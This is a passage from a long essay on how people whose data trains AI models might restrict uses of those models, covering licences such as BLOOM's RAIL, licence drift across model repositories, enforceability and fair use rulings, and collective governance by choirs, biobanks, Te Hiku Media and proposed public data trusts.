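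A hospital could use this method to send scans to one diagnostic model, knowing that a leaked copy of the scans would be nearly useless to others. But the hospital would need access to the model's weights to make the noise, and the method can't protect material that a developer has already trained on, only data given to a finished model. It also controls which model can read the data, but not what the model is used for. An army that obtained the authorised model could use it to read the scans, and so, probably, could anyone with a lightly retrained copy, because its first layer would be much the same. The blogger can't use the method because human readers would see noise too.

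### Who has to honour the switch

Whoever runs a modular model can load a module that its owner has forbidden. Ai2 published the weights of FlexOlmo's base and six of its seven modules, but not those of the educational text module. Pirchert and colleagues had to do without that one, but they downloaded the other six and made compressed versions without needing anything further from whoever had trained them. Owners therefore have to object to a use before their module becomes public, because nobody can recall the copies.

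A hospital could try to keep its module on its own server, but FlexOlmo may use the module in each of its 32 layers for every token, and each use would require a trip over the network. If each trip took 20 milliseconds, a 300-word answer of about 400 tokens could take more than four minutes. A searchable store needs only one trip per question, so it is a better fit for owners who won't hand anything over.

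A hospital that contributes a module would have to trust whoever controls the switch, either the developer or an independent body acting for several owners. It could check whether a public chatbot uses the module by planting an invented fact in the module's training data and asking the chatbot about it, but it couldn't do this with a chatbot on an army's closed network.

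## Licences that forbid named uses

A hospital that can't check a developer's switch can still put its conditions in a licence. A behavioural-use licence lets people use data, code or a model for anything except a list of forbidden purposes. It needs no special model design, and developers have attached such licences to tens of thousands of models. But the list does little unless people pass it on and somebody can sue those who ignore it. Another problem for contributors is that the developer usually writes the list.

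### How the BLOOM licence works

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed that developers use licences to forbid uses they find unacceptable, as a complement to legislation. It suggested that "people who create data" could do the same. Developers adopted the idea as Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL.

One of the best-known licences of this kind covers BLOOM, a multilingual language model from a research collaboration called BigScience. BigScience (2022) dated the licence 19 May 2022, and AboutCode's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, a copy in a public database, lists all 13 forbidden uses. They include breaking the law, exploiting children, harassment, impersonation, medical advice and spreading provably false information in order to harm people. The last of the 13 is generating information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. A labeller who shared Kauffman's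 objection to border work would welcome that clause. The list does not mention war, so an army that stays within the law may use BLOOM. A political party may also use it to write leaflets, as long as the party discloses that a machine wrote them and doesn't spread harmful falsehoods.

Anyone who shares BLOOM or a modified version of it, or runs it as an online service, has to give recipients the licence and include the 13 restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with them. These duties also apply to models trained on BLOOM's outputs to imitate it, but not to ordinary text that BLOOM writes, such as a letter or summary.

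The licence is weakest on enforcement. BigScience reserves the right to restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to do this to a copy on somebody else's computer. The copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable. A user who starts a patent lawsuit over the model loses the patent rights in the licence, but no clause takes rights away from a user who breaks the use restrictions. BigScience would have to go to court and argue that its permission never covered the forbidden use. BigCode, a related project that built a model for writing computer code, made this argument easier by stating in its own licence that obeying the restrictions is "a condition to the grants".

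BigScience's licence uses "contributor" to mean BigScience itself and people who deliberately submit work for inclusion in the model, not authors whose web pages ended up in the training corpus. The licence doesn't cover the training data either, so those authors are not parties to it and have no say in whether anyone enforces its list of forbidden uses.

### How many models carry such licences

Most developers who publish models do so on Hugging Face's website. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted the licences there in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. In September 2022, about 1% of licensed models had a RAIL licence. By January 2024 the share was 24%, or 41,700 of 174,163, and another 3,566 models used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which also forbids certain uses. Much of the growth came from image generators, because Stable Diffusion had adopted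 a RAIL licence and people publish many adaptations of that model.

A year later, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found behavioural-use licences on 12.1% of nearly 650,000 licensed models and open-source licences on 61.5%. This later count includes Llama. The number of models with a list of forbidden uses had therefore risen from about 45,000 to about 78,000, but their share had roughly halved. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) put the share at 19% in April 2025. Its figure is probably higher because it grouped licences differently.

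### Where a clause can drop out

Suppose that some drone hobbyists publish 50,000 aerial photographs under a licence that forbids military surveillance. Four other parties then have to keep the clause alive:

1. A collector copies the photographs into a larger dataset. The clause disappears if the collector puts one unrestricted licence on the whole collection.
2. A developer trains an image model on the dataset. The clause disappears if the developer decides that training needs no permission, or publishes the model under terms of its own.
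3. A company trains the model further to recognise vehicles. The clause disappears if the company picks a standard open-source licence when it uploads the result.
4. A programmer builds a mapping application around the vehicle model. The clause disappears if the application's licence and notices don't mention it.

A defence contractor that buys the application may then never learn about the hobbyists' condition. If each of the four had an 80% chance of keeping the clause, it would have only a 41% chance of reaching the contractor.

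Real chances appear to be much lower. Jewitt and colleagues traced datasets and models from Hugging Face into 136,375 software projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and compared the licences at each link. They classed 17.5% of the links from a dataset to a model as violations, and 35.5% of those from a model to an application. At the second stage, the type of licence made a large difference:

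| Type of licence on the model | Applications with a licence of the same type |
|---|---|
| Permissive (little beyond credit required) | 91.9% |
| Copyleft (modified versions must stay open) | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (a weaker form of copyleft) | 1.7% |
| Written for AI, often with forbidden uses | 0.4% |

Swapping a licence written for AI for a permissive one accounted for 85% of the violations at this stage.

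These figures measure how rarely people mention the restrictions to the next user, not how often anybody breaks them. They also depend on how strictly one reads the licences. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which make no provision for AI licences, the violation rate for applications fell from 35.5% to 3.2%. Many of the applications probably don't include the model but download it from Hugging Face, where the original terms still apply to whoever runs the program.

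People who adapt a model sometimes replace a licence that forbids named uses with one that doesn't. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million models on Hugging Face and recorded which adapted models had a different licence from their parent. Google's licence for its Gemma models lists forbidden uses. When adapters changed that licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such a list.

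Carelessness probably explains more of this than defiance. Permissive licences require little more than keeping the licence text and a copyright notice, and people neglect even that. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. Only 5.75% of the applications built on models with the proper notices kept those notices. Software could fix much of this by copying the terms automatically. Jewitt, Li and colleagues built a prototype that found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications.

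### Can anyone enforce the list?

Open-source licences are enforceable through copyright. Someone who copies a program without obeying its licence can't defend themselves by saying they never agreed to it, because without the licence they had no right to copy the program. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that copyright probably can't be used this way to enforce model licences under American law, because nobody owns a copyright in the weights.

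Copyright protects what a human author creates. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but an automatic process sets the model's billions of weights. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an AI system to giving "instructions to a commissioned artist", and Henderson and Lemley think training a model is much the same. They add that weights work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright doesn't cover procedures. The best reply is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though programmers don't write it directly. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a person did write.

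A developer could also argue that its weights contain compressed copies of works it owns. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer will, because authors make the same argument against developers. The Munich court accepted that argument for the nine lyrics in GEMA's case. If that reasoning holds, the songwriters may have a stronger copyright claim to part of OpenAI's weights than OpenAI does.

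Even if copyright protects model weights, a ban on military use may not count as a condition of the copyright licence. American courts distinguish such conditions from ordinary promises, and at least one appeal court requires a condition to have some connection to the rights that copyright grants, such as the right to copy. BigCode's wording helps but may not be enough, since fighting a war is not an act that copyright controls.

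Without copyright, the developer has only a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from the official source. But people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and anyone who downloads such a copy has not agreed to the developer's terms. American courts also disagree about when federal copyright law overrides a contract that tries to create similar rights. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing products to do worst in court, but leave open the possibility that some narrow terms on responsible use could survive.

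Winning a lawsuit might not achieve much either. A developer that gives a model away for free would struggle to show a financial loss when an army uses it. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a blog post about a RAIL licence, warns that a successful lawsuit might yield only a promise to stop, "cash value nil", and the lawyers would still have to be paid. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over its responsible-use terms, although people were openly using image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The city attorney of San Francisco did sue the owners of websites that offered to make such pictures, but under state law, not a licence. Meta sent takedown notices when unofficial copies of Llama spread in 2023, but gave up as the copies multiplied.

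Henderson and Lemley therefore want legislatures to ban harmful uses instead of relying on private terms. Such bans would bind people who never saw a licence, but they would help contributors only when most voters or legislators agreed with them, so a pacifist would gain nothing if the law permitted military AI.

Contributors with some bargaining power could close part of the gap by contract. A voice actor or a collecting society could license recordings only if the developer promised to include a given clause in the model's licence, never to waive it, and to let the contributors sue over a breach. Many legal systems allow a contract to give rights to people who haven't signed it. The arrangement would still bind only the developer and whoever signed the developer's terms.

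### Does training need permission?

Contributors could attach the list to the data itself, as the hobbyists did. Ai2, the institute behind FlexOlmo, released a large text dataset called Dolma under a licence that forbade weapons development and military surveillance, according to McDuff and colleagues' 2024 comparison. Ai2, not the people whose web pages were in the dataset, chose those terms.

A data licence can restrict a developer only if the developer needs the permission it offers. In the United States this depends on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts decide whether it applies by considering, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. If training is fair use, a developer that finds the hobbyists' photographs on the open web can ignore their clause.

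American courts have not settled the question. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The ABA Journal reported that the judge found infringement in the use of 2,243 headnotes, short summaries of points of law. In June 2025 two judges in California ruled on training with books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the judge held that training on books was fair use but treated Anthropic's library of pirated copies separately. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the authors lost because they had not shown enough harm to the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both rulings depended on the evidence in those cases.

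On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the judgment against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges emphasised the case was not about generative AI, though lawyers expect to argue over how far the ruling applies to cases that are. The largest of those cases combines about a dozen lawsuits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI before a judge in Manhattan. The parties asked the judge in September to decide the fair use question without a trial, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The question was still undecided in November 2026.

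A victory for the authors would only indirectly help contributors who object to a use. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the appeal judges cared what Ross's model was for. They cared that Ross meant to compete with Westlaw, though, and an army's chatbot doesn't compete with a novel. But if training needed permission, rightholders with enough bargaining power could make a ban on military use a condition of agreeing, as they can with the European opt-out.

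Contributors who keep their material off the open web are in a stronger position. A developer that has to sign an agreement to get a copy is bound by its promise even if training is fair use, though the same doubts about copyright law overriding contracts apply.

### Whose values are on the list

McDuff and colleagues compared seven licences in a 2024 study. Almost all banned discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only three restricted military use: those for Llama 2, Ai2's models and data, and a robotics platform called GRID. They also interviewed four people who had released projects under such licences to find out why developers choose them. One mentioned "concerns within the community and internal values about uses of the model".

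They also built a website where people can assemble their own licence from ten compulsory and 15 optional clauses. Users had created 308 licences by May 2025 and seldom chose the clauses on warfare, injury and death. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people thought such uses of a text or image generator unlikely. That seems a reasonable guess about developers' worries, but it is weak evidence of which clauses a photographer or a labeller would have chosen.

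BigScience consulted more widely than a company would. In a discussion post, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, yjernite explained that the licence came out of conversations among many of the project's participants, and asked for comments. A researcher objected that the duty to label machine-written text affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking prose. The makers of Stable Diffusion dropped this duty and the ban on impersonation when they adapted a later version of the licence. People whose photographs had trained the image generator might well have wanted to keep that ban.

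A developer's own list of forbidden uses offers little protection, because the developer can make exceptions to it. Meta's terms for Llama 2 banned military use, but in November 2024 Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, could use Llama. The ban stayed in place for others. The people whose writing had trained Llama had no part in setting the ban or making the exception.

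A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an older Llama model. Meta called this use unauthorised, but the researchers already had the weights, and the ban evidently didn't stop them. It probably had some effect on American contractors, whose lawyers read licences, since Meta would otherwise have had little reason to lift it for them. A clause against military use may therefore work mainly on armies whose suppliers worry about being sued, and those are often the customers a developer is most tempted to exempt.

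### The open-source objection

Many programmers reject lists of forbidden uses on principle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept a licence that stops people from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. McDuff and colleagues' 2025 paper traces the objection to the free software movement's four freedoms, one of which is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The Initiative's later definition of open-source AI keeps that freedom.

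There are practical reasons for the rule. A typical program combines many components by different people. If 30 components each had a list of ten forbidden uses, a small company would have to check 300 clauses, and some would rest on values that other contributors reject. One programmer might exclude arms makers and another abortion clinics. Most of the burden would fall on careful users, because careless ones don't read licences.

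In reply, the software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke released the Hippocratic Licence in the autumn of 2019, soon after Vargo deleted Chef Sugar in protest at Chef's immigration contract. It combines ordinary open-source permissions with a ban on uses that violate human rights, with the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the standard. Ehmke argues that people who write software share responsibility for what it makes possible, so they should not have to offer it to everyone. The Open Source Initiative can refuse to call such a licence open source, but nobody is obliged to give software away without conditions.

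Relying on the Declaration, a single widely accepted document, partly answers the worry about 300 clauses. But a judge in a dispute over a software licence would have to decide whether an immigration agency, for example, violates human rights. And because the Declaration does not prohibit all war, the licence would not satisfy a pacifist.

The objection is strongest against programmers who published their code under an open-source licence, since they agreed in advance to let anyone use it for anything. It is weaker against a novelist or a Pokémon Go player, who never agreed to that. Conflicting lists are still a practical problem for them, unless they can agree on terms as a group, as some communities do for their own data.

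### Seeing how people use a model

A licensor has to find out that somebody has broken a clause before enforcing it. McDuff and colleagues concluded in 2025 that tools for this are "severely lacking". Software can detect which model a program uses, but not whether the program sorts holiday pictures or surveillance footage. Developers can hide a statistical mark in a model's outputs, or test whether an unknown model derives from theirs. Either method could expose a fake news site, but would be far less useful against an army, which normally keeps its model's outputs secret.

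A company that keeps its model on its own computers can at least watch its customers. Henderson and Lemley mention that OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. But monitoring means reading what customers write, which many would resist. Henderson and Lemley also found that some companies don't build safeguards for everything their terms forbid. For example, the terms forbid unsupervised medical, legal and financial advice, but the models would still answer requests for it.

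It is even harder to observe how military customers use a model. In June 2026 The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not know what role, if any, the company's model Claude had played in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Claude was reportedly part of the American military's Maven targeting system at the time. Maven grew out of the programme for which Figure Eight's workers marked buildings and trees. If Anthropic's chief executive can't tell how the model was used, a contributor could not find out alone. Some governments also refuse to accept limits on how they use a model.

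Most of what the public knows about contested uses comes from company announcements, contracts and journalists, as in the Pokémon Go case. So a contributor who negotiates a ban on military use should also ask for a way to check compliance, such as a yearly list of the developer's customers by sector or an auditor with access to its contracts. Such a list would have shown Pokémon Go players that Niantic Spatial had a defence partner, but not what that partner's customers did.

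## How contributors could decide together

If 10,000 contributors can each veto a use, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting, they will block nearly every use, including those that 9,990 of them don't mind. With the same chance of objecting, a group of 690 would allow about half of uses, and a group of 20 would allow 98%. But even a small group can block a more divisive use. If one person in ten objects to selling a model to the police, a group of 15 will contain at least one objector about four times in five. Contributors who want to control a shared model therefore need a way to decide as a group, and most of them will sometimes disagree with the result.

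### Four rules

Under majority vote, a use goes ahead unless more than half of the voters oppose it. This nearly always produces an answer, but a mild preference counts as much as a serious moral objection, so a pacifist minority could lose every vote on military customers.

A threshold rule blocks a use once a set number of people object. Suppose there are 10,000 contributors and it takes 20 objections to block a use. If each contributor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting, a use attracts ten objections on average, and the rule blocks about one such use in 290. A use that one contributor in a hundred opposes would attract about 100 objections, and the rule would almost certainly block it. These figures assume that people decide independently. In reality, a newspaper story or a campaign can persuade hundreds at once, and it isn't hard to find 20 determined people among 10,000.

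An elected steward can read a contract, question the customer and answer within a week, which 10,000 people can't do together. The members can vote the steward out, but between elections they depend on the steward's judgement, which may be influenced by whoever pays the steward's salary.

A group can also agree in advance on a list of forbidden uses, like the one in BLOOM's licence. Customers then know which uses are forbidden, but the list can't include uses that nobody has thought of yet. Te Hiku Media in New Zealand and the Choral Data Trust in Britain both combine written limits with a steward who handles other cases, although the contributors don't elect the steward directly in either case.

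### How far donors disagree

Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for medical research, face a similar problem because donors give samples before anyone knows which studies will use them. For *The moral concerns of biobank donors* (2016), De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults in June 2014. The 1,593 respondents were members of the public imagining a donation, not actual donors. Of these, 68% would give a sample for any study the biobank approved. The researchers then described seven morally sensitive kinds of research and asked whether people would still donate if their sample might be used for each.

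| Possible research | Still willing, of all respondents | Would-be donors who changed their minds, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Safer abortion methods | 49.5% | 27% |
| Patents and profits for companies | 55.2% | 19% |
| Vaccines against biological weapons, which might involve making such weapons | 56.5% | 17% |
| Genes that make some people more violent | 58.1% | 15% |
| Origins of ethnic groups | 64.0% | 6% |
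| Growing human organs in pigs | 64.2% | 6% |
| Stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% | 0% |

The last column is a minimum calculated from the other figures. Willingness fell from 68% to 49.5% once abortion came up, so at least 27% of the would-be donors (18.5 of 68 percentage points) dropped out. Of the 1,083 people who had agreed at first, 762 (70%) refused at least one of the seven uses.

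If everyone who was unwilling to donate also voted against the research, a majority of the whole sample would reject only the abortion research, by a margin smaller than the survey's likely error. A rule that let 10% of would-be donors block a study would stop at least four of the seven, and an individual veto would almost certainly stop all of them. The assumption is rough, since someone can refuse to give their own tissue to a study without wanting to forbid it.

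A majority would also have approved research on the origins of ethnic groups, which was part of what offended the Havasupai, a tribe too small to outvote the rest of the country. Trust also differed between groups. Before the survey raised any particular use, 71% of white respondents agreed to donate, but only 49% of Black respondents did.

*Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper on the same survey, reports what people thought of five consent rules.

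| Rule | Unacceptable | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Consent once to everything | 43.6% | 37.8% |
| The same, after a warning that some research may trouble some people | 28.1% | 4.2% |
| The same, with news of current studies and an option to withdraw | 29.2% | 6.2% |
| The same, except for types of research the donor rules out from a short list | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| Separate consent for every study | 43.0% | 45.0% |

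About as many respondents disliked a system of constant requests as disliked having no say. More than a quarter rejected even the most widely accepted rule. The drawbacks mentioned in the descriptions of the rules, such as higher costs or fewer samples, probably put some people off.

De Vries and colleagues found that the kind of research people objected to made little difference to which rule they preferred, although people with more objections were more likely to call blanket consent the worst. Someone who opposes abortion research and someone who opposes company profits might therefore agree on a procedure.

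The donor's personal list doesn't transfer well to AI. A biobank can honour it by leaving one person's sample out of a study, but a developer can't leave one writer's work out of a single use of a model unless it built the model from parts it can switch off. With an ordinary model, honouring 10,000 personal lists would let any one contributor block a use for everyone, so the group needs a single list.

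### Fifteen choirs

The Choral Data Trust is an attempt to write one for singers. In 2024 the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded 15 community choirs from across the United Kingdom, performing songs the pair had composed to train singing models for *The Call*, an exhibition at Serpentine, a London art institution. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how Serpentine then asked the singers what should happen to the recordings.

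A survey of the singers drew more than 100 responses. Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people training one. The singers had met the two artists and knew their plans. A yes-or-no question about AI training would not have shown this difference. More than 92% wanted credit for their choir, and 34% wanted it for themselves. Some said "data" was a "dehumanising" word for their singing.

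A separate poll used Polis, software that shows people short statements, lets them agree, disagree or pass, and groups those who vote alike. One of the three resulting groups was fairly relaxed about reuse, while the other two opposed public sharing and commercial use. Despite this disagreement, 90% agreed that Serpentine should share the dataset with users who comply with the licence, and around 80% were interested in non-commercial sharing with credit to the choirs. Only 37 of the hundreds of singers voted, so it is uncertain how well the results represent the rest.

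The legal structure pools rights the singers hold individually. Through one agreement, they use their rights as performers to set terms for the recordings. Through another, soloists, whose voices are identifiable, can ask a company linked to Serpentine to exercise their data protection rights for them. As a "trusted data intermediary", the company also signs and enforces licences. Jennifer Ding, the paper's lead author, was the data steward who dealt with the choirs.

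Serpentine's (2025) licence lets people use the recordings for their own non-commercial art, education, research or private purposes. Anyone with another purpose must write to Serpentine to explain that purpose and who will take part, and Serpentine may refuse. A company building surveillance software would therefore have to ask, as would an army that wanted the recordings for operations, though a military research laboratory might argue that the licence already permits its work as research.

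The control weakens once someone publishes a model trained on the recordings. The publisher must release it under a Creative Commons licence that lets everyone use it non-commercially and has no clause about war. An army could argue that it isn't a commercial user because it sells nothing. A licensee who breaks the terms for the recordings must delete them, but the terms don't require deleting the model. The terms also rely on a code of conduct for models, but have a blank placeholder where the code's web address should be.

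So far the trust has had little to refuse. According to Serpentine's *UK Choral AI Dataset*, the page that accompanies the release, only a 5.81-gigabyte preview of the roughly 240-gigabyte collection was available in 2025, and people had downloaded it 21 times in a month. Future Art Ecosystems' project page, *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, mentions difficulties with participatory decisions and legal constraints.

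### Consent to training, control of the model

Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, examined the choirs' arrangement alongside other artist-run schemes. They looked at who controls the files, the terms for sharing them, the training and the resulting model. They found that creative groups had managed to control the files and terms, and that several had secured consent to training. Control of the finished model, including who may adapt, deploy, pass on or withdraw it, remained unsettled.

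Their example of strong self-government is the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative that artists formed after their gallery dissolved in 2023 and returned its assets to them. Each studio keeps its own archive, with copies on other members' computers. The members share a commission on sales every year and vote each quarter on who looks after the system. They can withdraw a work from the archive, but they have no equivalent power over a model trained on it.

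Perry and colleagues say that the choirs agreed to training but do not decide who may adapt the model or on what terms it circulates. This is slightly too strong, because the licence does set terms for models that other people publish. But Serpentine issues the licence and decides on exceptions, so the singers have influence through Serpentine as steward but do not vote on any particular customer.

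Keeping data on contributors' own devices protects their privacy but gives them no control over what the model does. In federated learning, each person's device uses that person's data to work out how the model should change and sends only the changes to a central server. Google trains the predictions in its phone keyboard this way and keeps the resulting model, while what people type stays on their phones.

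Perry and colleagues also point out that somebody has to do the work of stewardship. If that work is unpaid, it goes to whoever has time to spare, and the people a trust is meant to help often have the least spare time.

### Te Hiku Media

One organisation has kept control of the model too. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster and technology charity in the far north of New Zealand, belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, according to a release by the public broadcaster RNZ (2024). Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech for it, according to *Power to the People?* (2022). That was enough to build speech recognition for a language that New Zealand's government had suppressed for decades.

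Technology companies then tried to buy rights to the data, and Te Hiku refused. In *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, Gazibara quotes a Te Hiku staff member: "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service". Te Hiku built its own transcription and pronunciation tools, and it lets outside programmers use its models through an API, which allows their software to send requests to Te Hiku's.

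Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* is based on *kaitiakitanga*, usually translated as guardianship, which it extends to "the models derived from the data" and to the tools that use them. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists the uses the license forbids: surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty, which hold that Māori should govern Māori data. Anyone who wants access must sign a binding agreement to respect these limits.

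The list doesn't name war, but its last item is broad enough for the guardians to refuse a use that nobody foresaw. Users without their own copy of the model also depend on Te Hiku for continued access, whereas BLOOM users already have the weights.

The guardians decide according to *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols, and the licence does not provide for speakers to vote. A programmer who sends recordings through the API remains their guardian. For the pronunciation app Rongo, however, Te Hiku Media is the guardian of everything people share and may use the recordings to improve its models. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that contributors to Te Hiku's archive of around 1,000 hours of Māori speech keep ownership of what they gave.

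A government lab also uses the licence by default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. It writes the terms into the image, report or video itself so that they don't get lost. That is sensible, since clauses drop out when people pass data on, but it works better for a video than for model weights.

Kukutai attributes much of this to circumstances that few other contributors share. Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population. The 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds their authority over their treasures, and New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as one of these treasures. The tribes also have money and political influence, partly from settlements of Treaty claims.

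Even so, New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Te Hiku can refuse requests for access, but its licence doesn't bind a company that collects Māori text from the open web. In November 2026 the technologist Amber Craig was still urging Māori not to hand data to companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

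### A public trust for web data

Most people's writing is already on the open web, and no organized group such as a tribe or choir holds it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national public trust to act for the people who wrote it. A lone contributor has little bargaining power because a developer loses nothing if a few pages are withheld. A trust that controlled access to most of the useful data could bargain on contributors' behalf.

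The trust would collect text and images from the web, and add data that users of large platforms chose to transfer or that the government ordered the platforms to hand over. Paid labellers could contribute their work too. Commercial developers would pay a share of their revenue for access, and some of the money would support artists and others whose work the models depend on. The trust could also require developers to undergo audits, or to keep a model on their own servers instead of releasing its weights. These powers would let it restrict uses, but Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with low-quality content, lost jobs and the distribution of profits, and don't propose a list of forbidden uses.

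Under Chan and colleagues' proposal, a board of trustees would decide, drawing on a range of social perspectives and reporting regularly to the legislature. They leave the rest of the governance for later, but they do consider how a government might capture the board. In their example, which is close to what contributors fear, the state wants to build a model for its intelligence services, and the trustees think the privacy risks are too high but give in under pressure. To guard against this, Chan and colleagues suggest making the board as independent as a central bank and giving it some income of its own from royalties.

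The trust would also have to know whether a developer had secretly trained on other data, because its bargaining power disappears if developers can go around it. The proposed check has three parts:

1. The trust hides secret pairs of questions and answers in its dataset. A model that really trained on the data should give the secret answers.
2. The developer hands over copies of the model saved during training, with a record of the data it used between them. The trust repeats some stretches of the training and compares the results.
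3. The company that runs the developer's computers confirms that the model on sale is the one the trust checked.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in this plan. They don't know whether any way of hiding the pairs would be reliable, hard to detect and harmless to the model. Repeating all the training would cost as much as the original run, and no method of choosing which parts to repeat has a formal guarantee against cheating. If a developer uses its own computers and shows nobody the final weights, the trust can check little. They also think a ban on collecting data from the web would be infeasible, so developers would need some reason to come to the trust.

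The trust's leverage depends on how much developers need human data. The proposal recommends setting up the trust early because it will lose leverage if models learn to produce good training data for one another.

### People who never joined

The choirs and Te Hiku controlled their recordings before any outside developer had them, and they knew who had made each one. Perry and colleagues note that a small collection can carry a record of each item's origin, so people can in principle trace whose work a model was trained on, which they can't do with a scraped corpus. Both groups could also rely on an organisation that predated the dispute. Māori speech recordings were scarce enough that companies offered money for them. People who post on a forum have none of these advantages, and they may have no connection to one another beyond the website.

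Large groups of contributors can act together. GEMA can act for a large body of German songwriters because each has signed over rights that the courts enforce. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022) gives the Wikimedia projects, which include Wikipedia, as another example. Their many volunteers settle disputes about content largely by themselves, helped by tools they built for the purpose. But they govern only what goes into the encyclopaedia. Its open licence lets anyone reuse the text for any purpose, so the volunteers have no say over a military model trained on it.

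Every group also speaks for people who had no part in its decisions. At the choirs, these are the singers who didn't vote. Te Hiku belongs to five northern tribes, but according to *Power to the People?* its recordings came from Māori speakers across New Zealand. A team at the University of Waikato is building a separate voice model because, one member told the Waikato Herald, a single standard form of the language loses the richness of its dialects. If the two groups disagreed about a customer, neither would have obvious authority over the language as a whole.

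Almost no one whose data came from the web would hear about such a scheme. Treating silence as consent would let the few who do hear decide for the rest. Sony AI's proposed registry instead treats silence as refusal, which would put most of the web off limits, including the work of people who would have said yes.

Copyright law has a partial solution in extended collective licensing, which Nordic countries have used for decades. A society that represents many authors in a field may also license the work of authors who never joined, as long as they can opt out. Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows member states to adopt such schemes where asking each author would be impractical. A society with this power could put a ban on military use into the licence for a whole class of works. It would need a better mandate than 37 votes, because the ban would also bind authors who don't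 object to military use.

The public trust has the same problem across borders. An American trust that collected the whole web would hold the work of Kenyan novelists and Dutch bloggers, who can't vote for the legislature that supervises it and so wouldn't have even the say that American taxpayers have.

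## When contributors' wishes conflict with other people's interests

Even if every contributor voted on how a model may be used, they would also be deciding for people who contributed nothing. If contributors keep a navigation model away from armies, soldiers may have to fight without it. If they stop a health chatbot from answering certain questions, patients have to ask somewhere else. Whether contributors should have that power depends partly on how much these other people would lose, and on whether those people deserve a say too.

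### Who else has a stake

Users come to depend on a model. A clinic that has built its advice line around a chatbot can't easily adjust if the developer removes a capability because a contributor objects to it. People who never use the model may have even more at stake. Software that helps a drone navigate without GPS could be used to deliver medicine to a village cut off by a flood, or to bomb it. The villagers have a stake in both uses, even if they never contributed data by playing Pokémon Go.

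Developers have put money and work into the model, and they lose income when they refuse customers. These interests matter, but less than somebody's life or health. Elected governments, by contrast, claim that voters have authorised them to decide certain questions for everybody, including contributors, and that no private group may overrule them.

### A say for the people a decision affects

The all-affected principle in political philosophy holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian. The best-known modern version, by the American political scientist Robert Dahl, applied only to governments, but many philosophers now apply the principle to companies as well.

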